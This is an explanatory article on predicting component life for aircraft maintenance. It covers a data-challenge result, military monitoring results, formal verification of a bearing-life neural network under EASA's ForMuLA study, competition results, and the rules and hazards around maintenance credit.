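The MathWorks team came first in the public test phase with a score of 0.35, where zero is perfect. On the final engines, the PHM Society's *PHM 2025 Data Challenge Ongoing Leader Board* (2025) lists the team twelfth with 97.69; the best score was 47.54. For a compressor with 5,000 flights left, in a set where the longest true remaining life is 12,500 flights, a prediction scores 0.35 if it is about 240 flights too high and 98 if it is about 3,950 too high.

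The organisers rescored the test entries every day and let teams resubmit without limit, so teams could adjust their methods to the test engines. They scored the final entries only once. The team also put the shuffled test files back in order by matching the engines' health from one file to the next, then corrected some predictions by hand. This helped in the test phase, but it can introduce information from an engine's later flights, which an airline would not have.

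### What military fleets have measured

Military services have been trying predictive maintenance since 2002, and more is publicly known about their results than about airlines'. In 2022, GAO found that they still did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts, though they had some striking successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Army credits monitoring with avoiding four serious accidents and with saving $215 million on Black Hawks over six years. The Navy estimates that it avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty parts on helicopters such as the H-1.

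These are estimates of what would have happened without the monitoring, so they all share the problem of the 75 replaced valves. Army officials told the auditors that they had neither a specific measure nor enough historical data to show cause and effect.

The Navy was the only service with its own measures, but these can mislead too. On the F/A-18 fighter, it aimed to reduce repairs after a breakdown from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. If a squadron does 100 maintenance jobs, 40 of them after breakdowns, and false alerts add 100 needless replacements, the share falls to 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. The squadron then meets the target without preventing any breakdowns. To detect this, the Navy would have to count breakdowns per flight hour and inspect the removed parts.

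By January 2026, the services had carried out nine of the 16 recommendations, according to GAO. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance or monitor its results. The Army expects its first formal programmes in fiscal year 2027.

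## A bearing-life network examined for use in aviation

An airline can add an inspection in response to an alert, but it needs an aviation authority's approval to skip a required inspection because a model predicts that the part will last. In 2023 the European regulator EASA and the supplier Collins Aerospace published a study of the evidence that could support such an approval, from a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Its test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment.

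The network is convolutional, like several of the turbofan networks. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its output is for maintenance on the ground. A wrong prediction could lead to a wrong maintenance decision but would not directly affect how the aircraft flies. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* how they wrote the network's requirements as mathematical statements and checked them with software.

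### Why ordinary software checks are not enough

Engineers check ordinary aviation software by linking every piece of code to a requirement and running tests until every piece has run. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation for Collins, explains that neither check works for a neural network. Its code consists of multiplications and additions that run for almost any input, so a few tests can run all the code but reveal little about how the network handles other inputs. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, because training sets all the weights together.

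Engineers therefore need another way to show that training has not produced unintended behaviour. Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a region, or finds an input for which it is false. Cofer describes its use on a network for avoiding mid-air collisions. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

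Testing cannot cover a region in the same way. If 16 readings can each take ten values, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

### Three requirements for a life predictor

Let f(x) be the life that the network predicts from a window of readings x. The Collins engineers check three kinds of requirement.

- **Stability.** Small changes in the readings must move the prediction only a little. If x′ differs from x by at most a chosen percentage in chosen readings, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest change the engineers accept.
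- **Monotonicity.** Worse readings must not raise the predicted life. If x′ shows more damage than x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x). Kirov and colleagues apply this to the whole sequence of values that a health indicator takes in the window.
- **If-then ranges.** If every reading lies between given limits, the predicted life must lie between given limits too.

The stability requirement addresses sensor error. A sensor accurate to 5 percent could read anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1 g when the true vibration is 2.0 g. If the predicted life changed from 300 hours to 100 within that range, sensor noise could determine whether mechanics replaced the bearing.

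### Proving a requirement for a tiny network

Suppose a network has two readings, vibration v and temperature t, both scaled so that higher values are worse. It has two hidden units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and it predicts the life in hours:

h₁ = max(0, v + t − 1)

h₂ = max(0, v − t)

predicted life = 100 − 20h₁ + 10h₂

With v = 1 and t = 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the network predicts 80 hours. The engineers want to prove that the prediction stays between 75 and 85 hours when each reading is off by up to 10 percent.

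1. Each reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The sum v + t − 1 therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference v − t lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. The lowest possible prediction is 100 − 20 × 1.2 + 0 = 76 hours, and the highest is 100 − 20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 86 hours. The upper bound is above 85, so this calculation proves nothing yet.
3. The bound of 86 is too loose because it combines the smallest h₁, for which both readings must be low, with the largest h₂, for which the vibration must be high. No pair of readings can do both. The engineers therefore split the region into two parts.
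4. Where v ≤ t, h₂ is zero and the prediction is 120 − 20v − 20t. This lies between 76 and 84 hours.
5. Where v ≥ t, the prediction is 120 − 10v − 30t, which also lies between 76 and 84 hours.

The prediction stays between 75 and 85 hours for every pair of readings in the region, tested or not. The same formulas prove monotonicity there, because the prediction falls as vibration rises in both parts.

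The network is not monotonic in other regions, where the predicted life can rise with vibration. With v = 0.5 and t = 0.2, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.3, so the prediction is 103 hours. If the vibration rises to 0.6 with t unchanged, the prediction rises to 104 hours. A proof that the network is monotonic in one region therefore doesn't show that it is monotonic in the others.

Verification software follows the same steps on a larger scale. It computes bounds for every unit, layer by layer, and splits the region when the bounds are too loose. Each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of parts, so 30 such units could produce about a billion. Most of the engineering effort in these tools goes into computing tighter bounds to avoid splits. Kirov and colleagues combined bounding with falsification, which runs the network on many inputs to look for one that breaks the requirement.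 If it finds one, the network fails the requirement and no proof is needed.

### The bearing networks in the 2026 verification competition

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the trained networks, the test data and the procedure for generating requirements. Collins entered three versions of different sizes in an annual contest between verification programs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2022 edition. The networks were still among the test problems four years later.

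Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give the settings and results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The stability checks change 2 to 16 readings in a randomly chosen test example by 5 to 40 percent. The monotonicity checks shift readings by 5 to 20 percent, and the if-then checks use ranges of different widths. The next table compares the bearing networks with three other sets of problems.

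| Networks | Checks | Proved by the best tool | Counterexamples found by the best tool | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Drone collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Image recognition, chosen for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63% |

Seven tools settled all 62 checks on the bearing networks. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about a second or less per check. The image problems look harder partly because their designers removed the easiest cases, but the image networks are also larger. EASA says the main obstacle to wider use is that verification can handle only networks of limited size, but the bearing networks are small enough to avoid this problem for checks of this kind.

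In 17 of the 62 checks, the tools found readings for which the network broke the requirement. Some of the checks allow changes as large as 40 percent, so this is not a failure rate for bearings in service. Engineers can examine the network on these readings, then retrain it or restrict its use to conditions in which the requirement holds.

The tools can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 entrants gave an incorrect answer or failed to give a valid counterexample at least once. One of the seven tools that settled every bearing check had 94 such results on other problems, and the winner had one. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a correct one. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers' longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that separate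 software can verify. Until then, agreement between several independently written tools, as on the bearing networks, is better evidence than a single tool's claim.

Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds each result. A network that barely meets its limit in the proof could slightly exceed it in use, so engineers should leave a margin.

### What a proof leaves open

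A network that predicts 500 hours for every bearing is perfectly stable, is monotonic because its prediction never rises, and passes any if-then check whose range includes 500. If an operator relied on it, every bearing with less than 500 hours left would fail in service. Adding 50 hours to every prediction of an accurate network would make every prediction too late without changing the network's stability or monotonicity. To find either error, researchers have to compare the predictions with when bearings actually failed.

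The requirements can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a bearing has 200 hours left, and a network correctly predicts this. A flake of metal then breaks off the bearing's track, which raises the vibration by 10 percent and cuts the remaining life to 40 hours. If the network may change its prediction by at most 20 hours for a 10 percent change in vibration, it will still predict at least 180 hours unless other readings also change. A strict stability requirement makes the network less sensitive to sensor noise, but it can also make the network slow to respond to real damage.

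The monotonicity requirement is based on the assumption that a higher reading means a worse bearing. This is often true, but the vibration of a cracked bearing can also fall for a while. A monotonic network could then predict a longer life for the cracked bearing and still meet the requirement.

Most of the proofs also cover only small regions. Proving stability for all possible readings is too hard, so Kirov and colleagues prove it around each test example. If each region covers 20 percent of the normal range of each of 16 readings, it contains 0.2¹⁶ of all the combinations, or about 7 in a trillion, and 10,000 such regions contain less than one ten-millionth. Real readings occur in only a small part of this space, so the proofs cover a larger share of realistic cases, but nobody knows how much larger. Kirov and colleagues left to future work both the evidence for extending the result from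 these regions to all possible readings and the limits on the error in doing so.

Even 16 readings may be too few to represent a faulty sensor. The turbofan networks use a window of 30 readings from each sensor, and a drifting sensor changes all 30. The proof is easy if the drift adds the same amount to each reading, because engineers can treat it as one unknown, but if the errors vary, the proof has to allow for 30 separate changes.

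Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes such properties easier to prove. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* describes a small model of if-then rules whose output can only fall as the estimated damage rises. The researchers argue that verification software could check this and three other properties, but they did not run any. They note that one of these properties, about the end of life, gives no protection against a failure that does not show up in the model's inputs. The same limit applies to any proof about the bearing network. On the two Super Pumas, a verified network would have received the same normal vibration readings as the existing system.

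### EASA's steps for approving learned software

Formal proofs are one part of what EASA calls learning assurance, which adapts the usual process for aviation software to models that learn from data. In the usual process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. For the bearing network, the steps of learning assurance would be roughly as follows.

1. The engineers define the conditions in which the network will work, such as the bearing types, loads, speeds and temperatures, and write its requirements.
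2. They collect data and check that the records cover those conditions completely and in realistic proportions.
3. They train the network and measure its error on bearings it has not seen.
4. They test the trained network for stability and for its behaviour on unusual inputs. The ForMuLA proofs belong mainly to this step.
5. They convert the network into the software that will run in service, and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
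6. They independently review whether the data and the training were adequate.

EASA published the first version of this guidance in 2021 for AI that assists people. In 2024 it extended the guidance to AI that works in a team with people and makes some decisions under their oversight.

The steps that involve data are the least settled. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find methods for them. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tested a range of existing methods. None could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors, and all needed expert judgement to interpret. They also reviewed mathematical limits on how much worse a model will do on new data, and found that some common ones tend to look better for models that do worse.

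MLEAP tested its methods on transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The data steps would be harder for a life predictor, because engineers can photograph more dents, but run-to-failure records from bearings in service hardly exist. If they train on test-rig bearings instead, they have to show that these represent bearings in an aircraft. In earlier tests, networks lost most of their accuracy when moved from one rig to another.

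EASA said MLEAP's findings would support its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742. In November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules for aviation, NPA 2025-07, for public consultation. An industry working group run jointly by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a separate technical standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard resembles EASA's steps. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote for a 2026 conference, Kirov described the standard as still in development. It is for learned software on board aircraft, so a predictor that runs on a ground computer may need separate guidance. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, the rules for assuring such maintenance software were still being written in November 2026.

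### Maintenance credit

Maintenance credit is official permission to let monitoring replace or postpone a required task. For airliners, the process for getting it includes MSG-3, the method that manufacturers, airlines and regulators use to decide which maintenance tasks a new aircraft type needs and how often. According to *Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020), the manufacturer then turns the agreed tasks into a planning document, the airline builds its own maintenance programme from that document, and the regulator approves the programme.

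Under an addition to MSG-3, an airline can propose health monitoring as an alternative to a scheduled task, but its national authority must accept that the software is effective and reliable. The fuzzy tree paper reports that this is allowed only for tasks that do not affect safety. A learned model could therefore be used this way for a valve whose failure delays a flight, but not for a gear whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

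The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance for helicopter health monitoring in 2003 and for airline systems in 2022. In *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, Meissner, Wicke and Wende compare the two. The helicopter guidance is among the more thorough and has three main parts.

- The applicant has to show that all the equipment works, from the sensors to the computers on the ground.
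- The applicant has to validate the credit with evidence that the algorithms and alarm limits are effective.
- The applicant has to write instructions for keeping the monitoring system itself in order.

The amount of evidence the FAA expects depends on what would happen if the system were wrong. Including ground computers matters because the one used for the helicopter G-REDL stored chip warnings without displaying an alert.

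A monitoring system that replaces an inspection has to be at least as good at finding the defect. If mechanics find 90 percent of cracked bearings by inspection, the system would have to detect 29 cracked bearings in a row to show at 95 percent confidence that it does as well, according to the calculation used for nuclear plants. If they find 99 percent, it would have to detect about 300 in a row.

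That rule suits detection better than life prediction, because an inspection either finds a crack or misses it, while a prediction can be wrong by 10 hours or by 500. Meissner and colleagues found no official minimum for how accurate a prediction has to be. They also found very little regulation of the skills and training that staff need when monitoring replaces scheduled work.

None of these documents names a learned life predictor that has received maintenance credit. Meissner and colleagues quote a source from 2020 to 2023 according to which regulators, operators and manufacturers did not yet recognise any certified credit for health management. They do not list individual approvals, so an airline may have obtained credit for a minor task without publicity. ForMuLA was a research study and did not give the bearing network credit.

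### How a wrong prediction could cause harm

ReMAP, a European research project that began in 2018, studied the hazards of maintenance based on predictions. Bieber and colleagues collected these hazards from accident reports, existing standards and maintenance specialists at the airline KLM. They also mapped who passes information to whom, both in KLM's current process and in a future one that uses predictions. The maps can be used to trace how an error would spread.

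At present, engineers set the maintenance tasks, planners schedule them for when an aircraft is in the hangar, and mechanics carry them out. The future process adds a data manager, who collects the sensor data, and a team that turns the data into remaining life estimates and failure probabilities for the people who set the tasks.

Overestimating a bearing's remaining life does the most direct harm. If the team estimates 400 hours for a bearing that has 100 left, the planner books its replacement for a hangar visit that comes after the failure. Nobody after the planner is likely to notice the error, because the mechanic receives a job card only when the replacement is due.

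Cancelling an inspection also removes a chance to find other faults. Bieber and colleagues note that mechanics create extra tasks when they see something wrong during planned work. For example, a mechanic who opens a panel to check a bearing may find a leaking hose beside it. If that inspection were cancelled, the leak would go unnoticed until someone opened the panel for another reason, even if a model had predicted the bearing's life perfectly.

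When a model predicts failure too early, the premature maintenance uses up hangar time and spare parts that another aircraft may need. Mechanics also take apart working equipment and can make a mistake when they reassemble it.

Bieber and colleagues drew dotted lines between the prediction team and the engineers who set the tasks in their diagram of the future process, because nobody had decided which group would be responsible for using the predictions. Without that decision, a correct prediction might not reach anyone who would act on it.

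A shared model can also make the same mistake on several parts at once. Suppose inspectors miss 1 percent of failing bearings, and their mistakes on two engines are independent. If a bearing is failing on each engine, they miss both in 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose a model also misses 1 percent, but because of a type of damage it never saw in training. If both bearings have that damage, it misses both, so the chance of a double miss can be as high as 1 in 100.

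Bieber and colleagues group the defences into human barriers and barriers based on assurance. The ForMuLA proofs belong to the second group and would help with only some of these hazards. A stability proof can show that slight sensor noise will not change a prediction from 100 hours to 400. It does not reinstate the inspection that would have found the leaking hose, or determine who reads the prediction.

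### Whether the rules are too cautious

The main argument for caution is that cancelling inspections removes a way to detect a bad model. If the model overestimates a bearing's remaining life, mechanics who still inspect the bearing can catch the error before it fails. Without inspections, the first sign of the error may be the failure. Regulators therefore need strong evidence before they approve the change, but the best evidence available for learned models comes from simulations, test rigs and a small number of machines in service. Proofs of stability do not show whether the predicted life is correct.

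Those who argue that the rules are too slow start with the waste in the present system. According to Bieber and colleagues, manufacturers lack exact data on how airlines use their aircraft, so they usually recommend shorter maintenance intervals than necessary. Airlines then bundle tasks into large checks. If a task is due every 750 hours and the check takes place every 600, mechanics do it 25 percent more often than the programme requires. Meissner and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance makes up 17 percent of an airline's direct operating costs.

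Without credit, an airline pays for the monitoring and still has to do the inspection. This weakens the reason to install good sensors, and fewer sensors produce less of the data needed to earn credit. The lack of a minimum standard for predictions makes this worse, because a company cannot plan a test programme without knowing what result would be good enough.

Slow adoption has causes besides regulation. Meissner and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 268 companies, in which about 40 percent did not plan to use predictive maintenance. Their most common reasons were the lack of a good business case (63 percent) and too little data (23 percent). The survey was not specific to aviation, where approval rules are stricter, so it probably understates the effect of those rules on airlines.

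Cofer proposes starting with software whose failure would have only minor effects. It could get approval after black-box testing against its requirements, with some extra information about the training data and operating conditions. Simple networks with a few well-defined inputs could eventually do more critical jobs if engineers can prove that they have no unintended behaviour. Cofer does not expect complex networks to meet that standard yet. A bearing-life network falls between these cases. It is small enough to verify, but its input is a whole window of readings, and how serious its errors are depends on which bearing it monitors.

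The strongest argument against the present rules is that they set no performance standard. Regulators could say how accurate a life prediction has to be, and how many failures an applicant has to show, without approving anything sooner. Airlines could then collect the evidence while they continue to inspect. If mechanics measure wear in the same bearing on 200 aircraft each year, the airline gets 200 comparisons a year of predicted and actual wear. Most of those bearings will be healthy, so the airline would have a good estimate of the false alarm rate within a year or two, but it would take much longer to learn how often the model misses a bearing that is about to fail.
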